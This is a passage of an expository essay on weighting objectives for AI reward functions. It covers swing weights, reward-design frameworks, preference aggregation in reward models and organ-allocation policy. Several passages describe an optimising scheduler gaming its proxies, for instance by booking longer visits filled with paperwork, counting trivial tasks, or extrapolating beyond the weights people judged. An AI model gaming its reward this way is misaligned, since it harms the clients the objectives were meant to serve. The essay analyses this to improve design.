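Even if tasks matter as much as private care, so that t is 100, Plan B ranks higher as long as c is above 20. A family can therefore settle the choice by saying only that tasks matter no more than privacy and that continuity matters at least a quarter as much as privacy. If the range of scores left the plans unranked, the analyst could report that instead of forcing an answer.

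Troffaes and Sahlin point out that swing weighting requires people to compare extremes that few have experienced. In their example, about removing an invasive species from a water system, they instead ask about small departures from normal conditions. A family could similarly compare losing one task a day with gaining one carer a month.

### The same weights over a narrower range

Suppose the agency decides that no client may have less than 80% private care, so the range becomes 80% to 100%. The family keeps its weights because privacy matters to them as much as before.

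Each percentage point of private care now adds twice as much to a plan's score, 0.417 ÷ 20 = 0.0208 instead of 0.417 ÷ 40 = 0.0104. A task that was worth 5.3 percentage points is now worth 2.7. If two plans have the same number of carers, but one offers an extra task and the other offers four more percentage points of private care, the first scores higher under the old calculation and the second scores higher under the new one, even though the family's values have not changed.

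The swing for private care is now half as large, so the family has to lower its score from 100 to 50 to keep the old exchange rates, assuming every percentage point is worth the same. The weights become 0.421 for tasks, 0.316 for carers and 0.263 for private care. A relative who sees privacy fall from the heaviest weight to the lightest may well object, though the family still values each percentage point as before. In a weighted sum, the claim that privacy is more important than tasks has no definite meaning until someone states how much of each is at stake.

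Experiments show that when an attribute's range changes, people adjust its weight by less than the theory requires. Von Nitzsch and Weber found this with both methods they tested in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* (1993). In *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (1995), Fischer found that people who rated importance directly did not respond to the range. Those who used swing weights, or who traded one attribute against another, responded, but too little.

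Monat (2009) reviewed this work in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, using an index that equals 1 when people adjust fully and 0 when they do not adjust. The average in von Nitzsch and Weber's study was 0.34. In Fischer's study, the index was 0.12 for direct ratings of importance, 0.62 for swing weights and between 0.63 and 0.78 for trade-offs. If the family made a third of the necessary change, lowering its score for private care from 100 to 83, one task would trade for 3.2 percentage points instead of 5.3.

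Monat suspects that people resist changing weights because it looks like changing their principles. An engineer comparing bridges that all far exceed the safety standard should give the remaining differences in safety a small weight, but it sounds callous to say that safety hardly matters. The weight people give may reflect their attitude to safety in general, just as some answers to contingent valuation surveys reflect general attitudes.

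Monat therefore proposes fixing the ends of each scale at levels that people would call terrible and excellent, regardless of the options available, and asking people how important each attribute is in the ordinary sense. In an example with three cars priced at $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100, a buyer gives price 70% of the weight. If the price scale runs only from the cheapest car to the most expensive, the cheapest scores 7 out of 10 and the most expensive scores 3, even though the most expensive costs $200 more and is better in every other way. If the price scale runs from $12,000 to $20,000, the most expensive car scores highest.

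When 42 people compared three similar cars, six ranked the cheapest above the middle one under swing weights, and nobody did under Monat's method. Monat counts those six as mistaken, but a thrifty buyer could reasonably decide that one extra mile per gallon and slightly better style weren't worth the $100 more that the middle car cost. Monat also chose cases in which swing weighting was likely to fail. The stronger evidence against swing weighting is that people whose two sets of answers disagreed had given a $200 price difference a median weight of 0.33, about the same as they gave to price in general.

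Fixed scales have one advantage for AI objectives. A system constantly encounters new options, and some will soon fall outside a scale based on the first few plans. But the method works only if people have the fixed scale's endpoints in mind when they judge importance, which Monat had not yet tested.

### More boxes, more weight

Weights also depend on how finely the analyst divides the list. Suppose an agency's form has one line each for tasks, continuity and privacy, and a consultant replaces the privacy line with separate lines for washing, dressing and using the toilet. According to Marttunen and colleagues, the average weight a large group gives each objective tends towards one divided by the number of objectives. That would raise privacy's share from a third to three-fifths. Every experiment they reviewed on this splitting effect found it, and it persisted even when researchers told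 people to avoid it.

The usual remedy is to weigh the main headings first and then divide each heading's weight among its parts. This has its own bias. People avoid giving headings very high or very low weights, so a part ends up with more weight under a heading with few parts than under one with many. Marttunen and colleagues looked for these effects in 61 real environmental and energy decisions. They found that weights seemed to depend on how many parts each heading had, but found no sign that people simply gave everything equal weight.

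A developer who averages the items in a rubric can produce the same distortion without asking anyone. If three items concern tone and one concerns safety, tone gets three-quarters of the weight.

### Nuclear waste and the managers' weights

Weights without money have no market price to match, so researchers compare methods with one another. Borcherding, Eppel and von Winterfeldt (1991), in *Comparison of Weighting Judgments in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, had 200 people weigh the attributes of possible sites for storing American nuclear waste. They used four methods:

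- In the ratio method, people judge how many times as important one attribute is as another.
- In swing weighting, they compare moves from the worst level to the best.
- In the trade-off method, they adjust one attribute until it makes up for a change in another.
- In pricing out, they say how much money each change is worth.

Borcherding and colleagues checked whether people's answers were consistent within each method, whether the methods agreed with one another, and whether the weights matched those of managers at the Department of Energy. The trade-off method was the least internally consistent. The ratio and swing methods were quite consistent and agreed fairly well with each other. Pricing out disagreed with the other methods but came closest to the managers' weights. The researchers concluded that the poor match with the managers' weights casts doubt on the ratio and swing methods.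 They recommended improving the trade-off method through careful interviews and using it together with pricing out.

Two weighting methods that avoid money can agree with each other and still share the same error. The ratio and swing methods both rely on judgments of importance, so a person who ignores an attribute's range will make the same mistake in both. Having to name a sum of money may make people think about how much is at stake.

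But the managers' weights were not the true ones. Managers who routinely compare safety measures with budgets may think in terms of cost, and people who have just priced everything in dollars may agree with them for that reason. Residents near a site might have given quite different weights. The study supports using money as a cross-check on other methods, especially when a decision maker already works with a budget, but it does not show that dollars measure what a safe site is worth.

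An older experiment, described by Gregory and colleagues, suggests that people's relative ratings of harms are more trustworthy than the dollar values those ratings imply. Researchers asked people to compare the seriousness of deaths from 34 causes with a standard loss to society, which was $1 million for one group and $10,000 for another. The first group rated a death from alcohol at 0.91 of the standard and the second at 0.89. Taken literally, the death was worth $910,000 to the first group and $8,900 to the second. But across all 34 causes, the two groups' ratings had a correlation of 0.94.

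The ratios between causes were therefore stable, while the dollar values were off by a factor of 100. If pricing out inflates every answer by the same factor, the error cancels when a designer divides one answer by another to find how many percentage points of privacy a task is worth, unless cost is itself one of the attributes. Some people also will not answer. In one survey that Gregory and colleagues cite, 35% of respondents either refused to say what they would pay for cleaner air or said zero, although their other answers showed that they valued it strongly.

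Montibeller and von Winterfeldt report that most analysts now use simple methods such as swing weights and check the results against a few trade-offs. They also list pricing out as a possible check. When the answers differ, the analyst asks the person why.

### From a list of objectives to a reward function

*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) adapts this approach to reinforcement learning and is meant to let non-experts produce a weighted sum without trial and error. Knox also led the study of driving rewards that allowed crash rates far above those of drunk teenagers.

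Shi and Knox begin, as Keeney does, by asking why each objective matters. Someone who wants a car to avoid traffic and construction wants to save time, and someone who wants it to avoid tolls wants to save money. The designer then chooses measurable proxies for these objectives, which Shi and Knox call outcome variables, such as the length of the trip in seconds or a passenger's satisfaction score. If a system could game one of these variables, they suggest using several, so that it can only do well on all of them by doing roughly what people wanted.

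Next, the designer removes unneeded variables. To find them, the designer draws a diagram of which variables affect which others. A variable counts as covered if it is in the reward or if all of its direct causes are covered. Suppose a client's distress during washing depends only on how long the visit lasts and whether she knows the carer. If the reward includes both, it covers her distress, so nobody has to interview her after every visit. Given the effort needed to measure each variable, a standard algorithm finds the set that covers everything the designer wants to account for with the least total effort.

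This can undo the separation of ends from means. The algorithm may replace distress, which matters in itself, with visit length, which matters only because hurrying upsets people. Visit length tracks distress as long as carers spend the extra minutes on the client. But a scheduler rewarded for minutes could book longer visits in which carers fill in forms, and the reward would no longer reflect the client's distress. Shi and Knox assume that designers can determine the causes, but even a correct diagram of today's causes may not hold once a system starts to exploit them.

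The last step fits the weights by asking people to choose between invented outcomes. Suppose a task is worth 1 point and a percentage point of private care is worth d, which lies somewhere between 0 and 0.4. The method looks for a question that splits the range in half:

1. It asks whether the family would rather have one more task or five more percentage points of private care. They choose the task, so 5d is less than 1 and d is below 0.2.
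2. It asks about one more task or ten percentage points. They choose the private care, so d is above 0.1.
3. It asks about one more task or 6.7 percentage points, and so on.

After five answers, the range is 0.0125 wide. With more attributes, each answer rules out some of the possible weights, and the number of questions needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of attributes. Shi and Knox prove how the method performs in theory but report no experiments with people.

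These questions improve on ratings of importance because they state exactly how much of each good is at stake. In Fischer's experiments, answers to trade-off questions like these adjusted best to the range, but in the nuclear waste study they were the least consistent. Shi and Knox's method guarantees that answers never conflict, because it never asks a question that earlier answers have settled. This is a weakness, since it also gives people no chance to contradict themselves.

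Suppose d is 0.05, but someone misreads the opening question and picks the private care. The method then discards every value below 0.2, so the family will choose the task in every later question, and the estimate will settle just above 0.2, about four times the true value. The recorded answers will not contradict each other, so they will not reveal the error. Repeating a few early questions in a different form would take little time and could catch it. It would also help to let people say that they cannot choose, which the method does not allow.

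### Testing a reward function against a ranking

Designers can also check a finished reward function by comparing its ranking of outcomes with a person's. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose a measure called the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. When neither ranking contains ties, it is:

(pairs ranked the same way − pairs ranked the opposite way) / all pairs

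A score of 1 means the rankings are identical, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. Ties change the denominator used to calculate the score.

In their example, a car earns 10 for arriving safely, 0 for staying parked and −50 for crashing. A trip with a 90% chance of arriving and a 10% chance of crashing has an expected reward of 9 − 5 = 4, so the reward function ranks it above staying parked, though most people would rank it below. The four prospects (arriving, staying parked, crashing and taking the trip) form six pairs. The two rankings agree on five pairs and disagree on one, so the coefficient is (5 − 1) ÷ 6 = 0.67.

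In a test of the measure, 11 people with reinforcement learning experience chose between reward functions for a simple simulated creature that had to find food and water. With only the reward functions and a domain expert's ranking of 12 sample runs, they picked the function that trained better agents 65% of the time. This rose to 93% when they also saw each function's coefficient, and to 95% when they saw a chart of the rankings as well. They also found the task less demanding with this added information.

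However, Muslimani and colleagues generated the expert's ranking from the time the creature spent without hunger rather than asking a person, and they judged the trained agents the same way. The result shows that people can make good use of an accurate summary, but it is not evidence about rankings from a family that is unsure or divided. Muslimani and colleagues also warn that the measure can mislead if a ranking does not reflect what the person believes.

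A reward function can also get a perfect score while still giving too little weight to crashes. If the designer changes the crash penalty from −50 to −91, the risky trip has an expected reward of 9 − 9.1 = −0.1, so it ranks below staying parked and the coefficient rises to 1. Yet the reward function still ranks driving above staying parked whenever the chance of a crash is below 9.9%. To detect this, the designer has to include a safer trip, such as one with a 1% chance of crashing. Muslimani and colleagues similarly advise choosing sample runs with very different behaviour, because faults elsewhere can go unnoticed when the runs are similar.

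### Outside the range that people judged

An optimiser looks for the highest score, wherever it lies. The family set its swing weights for plans with between six and 12 tasks a day. Suppose the scheduler finds a way to fit in 20, with ten different carers a month and only 60% private care. If it extends the same straight line, tasks alone earn:

0.333 × (20 − 6) ÷ 6 = 0.78

The plan scores higher than Plan B's 0.75 even though it has the worst level of both other attributes. Nobody in the family said how much a thirteenth or a twentieth task was worth.

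The weights can fail here for several reasons. Extra tasks may be worth less once the client is clean, fed and settled, and eventually they may exhaust her. Attributes that were independent within the old range may interact outside it. For example, she may tolerate a stranger every few days with nine tasks but not with 20. A measure may also stop reflecting the goal if carers reach 20 tasks by counting each curtain they open separately. Plans may also drop something they all used to include, such as an hour's rest after lunch, without lowering their score.

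A designer can limit the damage by giving no credit above the best level people considered, so that tasks beyond the twelfth add nothing to the score. The same cut-off at the bottom would be dangerous. If 60% private care scores zero and anything lower also scores zero, the scheduler can eliminate private care without lowering the score any further. A person should review any plan that falls below the worst level the family considered before the system uses it.

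Asking people again can correct the weights and the shape of the scales. The family could look at the 20-task plan, say how much the extra tasks are worth to them, and set new swing scores for the wider range. The best plans to ask about are those the optimiser has found, because they show where the old weights may no longer be right. Woodward-Clyde's planning committees updated its 1972 objectives in 1973 and again in 1974. The original committee had set its weights without explicitly considering the ranges, which Keeney counts among the first version's shortcomings. The updates also changed several of the measures, which new weights alone would not have done.

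New answers have the same weaknesses as the earlier ones. If people adjust their weights too little when the range widens, the second set will be wrong in a predictable direction, so the analyst should ask for trade-offs in stated amounts and read the exchange rates back to the client. The client's starting point has also changed. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt note that weights can depend on whether people think about improvements or losses, and a client who has grown used to 95% private care may now resist giving up points that she once would have traded for a task.

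Asking the family to set the weights again does not help if nobody has noticed the loss. If the family sees only the scheduler's figures for tasks, carers and privacy, it will reweight those three carefully, and the schedule will still leave out the client's hour of rest. Someone has to visit the client and see how she spends the day to notice that the rest is missing.

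## Combining the values of many people

When one plan must serve several people, the scheduler needs a rule for combining their preferences. Even if no one disputes how each person ranks the plans, different rules can lead to different choices.

### One house and three rules

Joan, Mary and Peter share a house, and the agency has to choose one morning routine for all three. It can offer Plan A, which completes the most tasks, Plan B, which gives the most privacy, or a compromise. Joan likes Plan A best and Plan B least. Mary and Peter think the opposite, and everyone puts the compromise in the middle. These invented figures show how much each person would pay per month for a plan, compared with the plan they like least:

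| | Plan A | Plan B | Compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joan | £500 | £0 | £300 |
| Mary | £0 | £100 | £80 |
| Peter | £0 | £100 | £80 |
| Total | £500 | £200 | £460 |

Plan A has the highest total willingness to pay, largely because Joan is rich. If she had the same income as the others and her figures fell to a fifth, the compromise would have the highest total, at £220, against £200 for Plan B and £100 for Plan A. Economists sometimes defend the unadjusted total by arguing that the winners could compensate the losers. Joan could pay Mary and Peter £150 each to accept Plan A instead of Plan B, and all three would be better off. But Plan A has the highest total even if she pays them nothing.

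If people vote between each pair of plans, Plan B beats each of the others by two votes to one. It would still win if Joan cared a hundred times as much, because a vote records only which plan she prefers.

The agency could instead put everyone on the same scale, with 0 for a person's least favourite plan and 1 for their favourite. Joan then gives the compromise 0.6, and Mary and Peter each give it 0.8. The totals are 1 for Plan A, 2 for Plan B and 2.2 for the compromise, which wins.

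This last method assumes that the gap between best and worst matters equally to everyone. It counts the gap as 1 for both Joan and Mary, even though Joan may only want her breakfast half an hour earlier, while Mary may dread having a carer wash her with the door open.

The scale also depends on which plans are on the list. Suppose the agency adds a fourth plan, in which carers wash Mary and Peter in a shared bathroom. For both, the drop from Plan B to this plan is ten times the drop from Plan B to Plan A. On their new scales, Plan A scores 0.9 and the compromise 0.98. Joan thinks the fourth plan is exactly as bad as Plan B, so her scores stay the same. Plan A now wins with 2.8, ahead of the compromise with 2.56, although nobody wants the fourth plan and nobody has changed their mind about the other three. Swing weights are sensitive to the range of options in the same way.

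### When one person gives a value unlimited weight

Suppose Mary says no benefit to anyone could justify washing her without privacy. If the agency counts doing so as an infinite loss, the plan with the best total will always protect her privacy, whatever Joan and Peter want. But if Peter also gives unlimited weight to having his insulin on time, and the only carer on duty cannot do both, every plan includes an infinite loss and the totals cannot be used to rank them. Very large finite numbers avoid this problem, but then whoever names the largest number gets their way, so everyone has a reason to exaggerate.

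Capping each person's loss stops anyone from dominating the total. On the scale from 0 to 1, Mary can lose at most 1, so Joan and Peter outweigh her if they each gain 0.6. But Mary claimed that nothing could outweigh her privacy. The cap reduces that claim to a strong preference, which 1.2 points of other people's convenience can outweigh.

If Mary has a right to privacy, the designer should stop counting her privacy in the total and make it a limit on every plan. The agency must first judge her claim, because another resident might give unlimited weight to never having a carer of a different race, and the two demands would look the same in a table of scores. The reasons for protecting one and rejecting the other come from law and morality, as they did when Posner and Sunstein excluded what people would pay to preserve segregation.

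### Arrow's and Harsanyi's theorems

Kenneth Arrow, who later co-chaired the NOAA panel on contingent valuation, proved around 1950 that no method of combining rankings can do everything people might want. His theorem applies when there are at least three options. It shows that no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a complete and transitive group ranking while meeting three conditions:

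- If everyone ranks one option above another, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how its members rank those two.
- No member's ranking always decides the group's.

Pairwise voting meets these conditions but can produce a cycle. If Joan ranks A first, then B, then the compromise, Mary ranks B first, then the compromise, then A, and Peter ranks the compromise first, then A, then B, then A beats B, B beats the compromise, and the compromise beats A, each by two votes to one.

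Arrow's theorem applies to rules that use only people's rankings of the options. A group can avoid the theorem's result by also comparing how much each person stands to gain or lose, but this requires a common unit. Money is the usual choice, but it can't measure gains and losses for people who refuse to put a price on what they care about. The theorem also assumes that each person can rank all the options.

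John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that a group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities if two assumptions hold. The first is that each member's preferences and the group's all meet the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions. The second is that the group is indifferent between two options whenever every member is. The theorem doesn't determine the weights, so someone still has to decide how to compare one person's loss with another's gain.

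Values that resist pricing can conflict with Harsanyi's assumptions. A client's preferences violate completeness if she cannot rank two plans, and Mary's violate continuity if she literally means that no benefit could justify any risk to her privacy. In 1967, Peter Diamond objected to applying independence to the group. Suppose two equally sick patients need the only available liver. If both have equal weight, the expected total is the same whether a doctor picks one or tosses a coin, but many people think the coin toss is fairer.

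### Eckersley's case against a single objective

Arrow's theorem concerns disagreement between people. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues that a single objective can fail even when there is no disagreement, because some widely shared moral beliefs contradict one another. He relies on theorems by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius about populations of different sizes. One of them works like this, with invented welfare scores:

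1. A population of 1,000 people has excellent lives, with a welfare of 100 each.
2. Raise their welfare to 101 and add 99,000 people whose lives are barely worth living, with a welfare of 1 each. Everyone in the original group is better off and the new lives are worth living, so the result is no worse.
3. Share the same total equally, so that all 100,000 people have a welfare of 2. Someone who cares about equality should find this at least as good.
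4. Raise everyone's welfare to 3, which is better.

In a complete ranking, these steps make the last population better than the first. But many people also believe that some population with excellent lives is at least as good as any number of people with lives barely worth living. No complete ranking can satisfy all these beliefs.

Eckersley concludes that systems making high-stakes decisions about human lives should not maximise a single function. He suggests that they leave some pairs of outcomes unranked, or assign probabilities to different rankings. He also proves that when comparisons form a cycle, at least two of them have to stay open, because if all but one hold, transitivity settles the last.

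He argues that these puzzles matter even at the scale on which present systems act, because a hospital system that allocates doctors' time already trades the length of some people's lives against the quality of others'. Learning the objective from people doesn't help, in his view, if the learned objective still ranks every pair of outcomes. Setting an exchange rate between total and average welfare doesn't help either, because a rate that seems sensible for today's population could let the total far outweigh the average in a much larger one.

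The best reply is to give up one of the conflicting beliefs. Some philosophers accept that enough lives barely worth living can outweigh a smaller number of excellent ones. Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build any such answer into a system while people disagree so widely. But his own proposal doesn't satisfy all the beliefs either, because a system that leaves two comparisons open doesn't affirm two of the beliefs. The system must also act despite the open comparisons. He suggests it could do nothing, ask a person, choose at random or look for a better option, and admits that none of these is ideal.

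We can also learn less from the theorems about home care than about decisions that affect who will exist. Eckersley expects similar conflicts between goods such as freedom, knowledge and fairness. He cites early results about fairness, but for most of these goods he offers only a conjecture. His argument is a good reason for designers not to hide a disputed moral answer in a weight, but it does not show that every scheduler with a scalar objective will do something terrible.

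### How reward models combine disagreeing judges

When developers train one reward model on many people's comparisons, they combine those people's values by a rule they may not have chosen. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that the standard Bradley-Terry method ranks options by their Borda count, a measure from voting theory of how often people prefer an option to another picked at random. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs and a model flexible enough to give every option its own score.

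Suppose 100 clients compare three schedules. Ninety of them wash themselves and slightly prefer to have more tasks done. The other ten need intimate care and find the quick schedule humiliating. If we could measure everyone's welfare on one scale, the figures might be:

| | Quick | Mixed | Private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the 90 clients | 10 | 9 | 7 |
| Each of the 10 clients | 0 | 90 | 100 |
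| Average welfare | 9 | 17.1 | 16.3 |
| Win rate against the other two | 90% | 50% | 10% |

The reward model ranks the quick schedule first, although that schedule has the lowest average welfare. The ten clients would have given the same answers if the quick schedule had left them with a welfare of 89 instead of 0, so their answers don't show how deeply it humiliated them. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average welfare from such comparisons, even with unlimited data. In their example, a college-admissions chatbot learns to say less about grants for low-income students because most of its users are well off.

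Ignoring the intensity of preferences can also protect people. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. They also show that the method ranks options by average welfare when judges differ only by random noise that affects every option alike, but a concern for dignity that only some clients have is not this kind of noise.

The Borda count also breaks Arrow's condition that the group's ranking of two options should depend only on how people rank those two. Suppose 60 of 100 clients prefer the quick schedule to the private one, and the other 40 prefer the private one. If these are the only options, the quick schedule wins. Now suppose there is also a spare schedule, which is like the private one but has fewer tasks. Everyone ranks it below the private schedule, but the 40 still rank it above the quick one. The private schedule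 now wins 40% of comparisons with the quick one and all comparisons with the spare, for an average of 70%. The quick schedule wins 60% against each, for an average of 60%, so it drops to second place.

A developer could therefore change which schedule wins by changing which alternatives people see. Clients could also change the winner by lying about their preferences. If the 60 claimed to prefer the spare schedule to the private one, the private schedule's win rate would fall to 40% and the quick one would win again.

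### Keeping people's scores apart

Siththaranjan and colleagues' remedy is a reward model that gives each option a range of scores instead of one. A wide range suggests that the judges disagreed or applied different standards. They tested it on a dataset in which some people had judged chatbot answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, with no labels showing the model which standard was used. On jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a chatbot give harmful answers, a standard reward model scored the harmful answer above the safe one 25.1% of the time. The best version of the new model, which judged each answer by the bottom of its range, did so 13.4% of the time. Its accuracy at judging helpfulness on ordinary prompts fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%.

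Judging options by their worst scores might also protect the ten clients who need intimate care. But it gives any group that dislikes an option something close to a veto, whatever its reason, and the comparisons still don't show how much either side could lose.

Newer methods keep more of the disagreement. Drago and colleagues' 2026 model, which can label two options as incomparable, learns a separate utility for each objective. *Beyond Predictions* (Vineis, Perelli and Tolomei, 2025) instead describes a system that learns a separate reward function for each stakeholder. The system predicts the outcome of each possible action and estimates how much each stakeholder would like it. It then tries several rules for reaching a compromise and keeps the one that does best on measures its users have chosen. In two case studies, it did better on several measures than systems that only predict outcomes.

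With this method, the agency could give the ten clients their own reward function, which would rank the quick schedule last. The agency would have to know that these clients form a group, whereas Siththaranjan and colleagues' model can detect disagreement that nobody has recorded. Users also have to decide which measures matter and how much, so they still face the problem of combining values, though it is now visible to them.

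Vineis and colleagues score every stakeholder's reward from 0 to 1 and say this makes the scores comparable "without loss of generality". That holds for each person's own ranking, which rescaling doesn't change, but not for a compromise between people. In the shared house, adding the plan with the shared bathroom changed the winner from the compromise to Plan A. The winner would also change under a rule that maximises the lowest score, because Plan A's lowest score would rise from 0 to 0.9 while the compromise's stayed at 0.6.

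### How far should a liver travel?

Groups can also look at what different weights would lead to before choosing any. In the United States, a donated liver can go to someone nearby or travel further to a sicker patient. Bertsimas, Papalexopoulos and colleagues, in *Balancing Efficiency and Fairness in Liver Distribution*, simulated hundreds of possible rules using records of patients and donors from 2010 and 2011. The rules belonged to seven families, most of which used districts or circles around the donor's hospital. One family ranked most patients by a score:

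score = urgency − λ × distance

Urgency is usually a patient's MELD score, which runs from 6 to 40 and rises with the risk of dying soon. λ sets how much distance counts against urgency. Suppose one patient has a MELD score of 34 and is 500 miles away, and another has a score of 28 and is 50 miles away. If λ is 0.02, every 50 miles offsets one point of urgency, and the nearer patient gets the liver with a total of 27 against 24. If λ is 0.01, it takes 100 miles to offset a point, and the sicker patient gets the liver with a total of 29 against 27.5.

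For each rule, Bertsimas and colleagues averaged 20 runs of the simulation. They counted deaths on the waiting list, after removal from it and after a transplant. They also recorded how far the livers travelled, what share went by air, and the recipients' age, sex and race. To measure geographic fairness, they compared how sick the typical patient was at transplant in different areas. An area where patients usually have to reach a sickness score of 35 is worse served than one where they get a liver at 25.

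These results allow policymakers to discard some rules without weighing lives against fairness. Suppose Rule X leads to 2,000 deaths a year and a regional variance of 12, Rule Y to 2,020 deaths and a variance of 14, and Rule Z to 2,040 deaths and a variance of 5. Policymakers who care only about these two outcomes can discard Rule Y, because Rule X is better on both. Rules X and Z are on the frontier, where improving one outcome means worsening the other. To choose between them, someone has to decide whether the fairer distribution is worth 40 more deaths a year. As Wang points out, the study left that decision to the policy community, and once policymakers fix a rule, it applies automatically to every later case.

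The frontier depends on which measures are used and how accurate the simulator is. Kasiske, Pyke and Snyder (2020), in *Continuous distribution as an organ allocation framework*, suggest that differences in transplant rates may measure unfairness between areas better than differences in urgency do. A rule that looks wasteful on one measure could be on the frontier on the other. They also caution that the simulator reliably predicts only the direction of a change, and their own figures suggest that it can get even that wrong. Before a 2013 reform that shared livers more widely, the simulator predicted that deaths in the most urgent category would rise from 458 to 502 per 100 years of waiting. The observed rate fell from 542 to 396.

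In February 2020 the national transplant network, OPTN, replaced its regional system for allocating livers with one based on circles around donor hospitals. *Improving Broader Sharing to Address Geographic Inequity in Liver Transplantation* later modelled how a policy change affects which offers patients accept. It concluded that the circles led to more refusals and a smaller benefit from transplants than the previous policy, with about the same geographic equity. If that is right, the public process produced a rule that was worse in some respects and hardly better in others, partly because the older simulator did not capture how patients would respond.

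OPTN also worked on a points score for livers. Its *Update on continuous distribution of livers and intestines* asked the public to help rank the score's factors. Minutes from OPTN (2025) record that HRSA, the federal agency that oversees the network, had directed it to pause this work by July of that year.

*Reshaping National Organ Allocation Policy*, by Papalexopoulos, Alcorn and colleagues, reports that people broadly agreed on which factors the score for allocating donor lungs should include but argued about the weights. The researchers built a tool that finds the weights most likely to produce the desired outcomes, so committee members could debate deaths and travel instead of percentages. The committee's proposal went out for public comment in August 2021, the transplant network's board approved it that December, and it took effect in March 2023. The researchers' simulations predicted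 about 20% fewer deaths on the waiting list, while the national transplant registry's simulations predicted 40% fewer.

People who compare answers for a reward model usually can't see what their choices will lead to, and nobody asks them to approve the resulting weights. An AI developer could borrow this part of the lung process by training several versions of a model with different weights and showing people how each one behaves. The comparison would still leave out goods that the developer doesn't measure.

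### Norms that fit a system's role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that developers should add up preferences at all. They argue that a combined preference may not track people's welfare or what is morally acceptable, gives people reasons to misreport their preferences, and ignores the variety of uses people have for AI. Developers also tend to confuse judgments about a single norm, such as whether an answer is rude, with judgments about whether the answer is worse overall.

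One proposal is that each AI system should follow standards suited to its role, and that everyone the system affects should have a part in negotiating them. A scheduler's role might resemble that of a good care coordinator, who obtains consent, keeps promises about familiar carers and doesn't let a wealthy client jump the queue. Joan, Mary and Peter could agree to all this and still disagree about how many tasks a morning should include. They might find it easier to agree on what a coordinator may never do than on how much a percentage point of privacy is worth.

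Wang objects that role norms can also leave options unranked. A coordinator should protect clients' privacy and make sure they get their medicine on time, but may be unable to do both if a carer is off sick. The norms may not settle which matters more then. Wang concludes that this blocks the proposal, but that seems too strong. Norms that can't pick the best plan can still rule out bad ones, and the role can include a rule for hard cases, such as asking the client. Wang also worries that alternatives to preference data rely more on experts and are therefore less democratic.

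Negotiation also needs a rule for when people fail to agree. If Mary can veto any standard, she has great power over the others, and the existing arrangements will tend to survive. If a majority can overrule her, her concern for dignity may disappear much as it did in the pooled data. Negotiation at least lets her explain why she objects, which may persuade the others.

### Recording why people want something

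Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, want AI systems to represent the reasons behind people's preferences. They argue that a preference ordering can reflect anything, including addictions, social pressure and passing fads. It also makes a moral disagreement look like a difference in taste. If one group ranks free speech above content moderation and another does the reverse, the orderings leave out the arguments that might bring the groups closer together.

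Distortions can build up as information passes between institutions. In an example from "Full-Stack Alignment", a person's wish for meaningful connection becomes an engagement score for the system that recommends posts, then a count of daily users for the company, then quarterly revenue for investors. The paper calls for the "full stack" of AI systems and institutions to work from what people value, which requires more than making the AI system obey its company.

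Edelman and colleagues propose thick models of value as an alternative. These models should separate lasting values from other influences on choice, represent values and norms that people share, and include enough of the reasoning behind a value to apply it in new situations. Edelman and colleagues also think it is inadequate to write values down in plain language, as developers do when they give a model a list of principles. Such text has no agreed structure, so a slogan can be mistaken for a value.

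In the shared house, knowing the residents' reasons could help the agency find a new option. Suppose Joan wants Plan A because her grandson calls at nine and she likes to be dressed by then, and Mary wants Plan B because carers used to hurry her in the shower. The agency could send a carer to Joan first and give Mary a later, longer visit. None of the three rules could have produced this plan, because they only select from the plans on the list. If the carer had time for only one of them, though, the agency might still not know whose reasons were stronger.

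The approach also requires someone to decide what counts as a value. Edelman and colleagues want to leave people free to hold different values while excluding things like addictions and fads. This will often be easy, but a manager under pressure to save time could dismiss Mary's wish for privacy as a habit she will get over. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that the approach is "still mostly theoretical" and has few implementations, so there is little evidence yet that a thick model would protect Mary better than a well-chosen limit on what carers may do.
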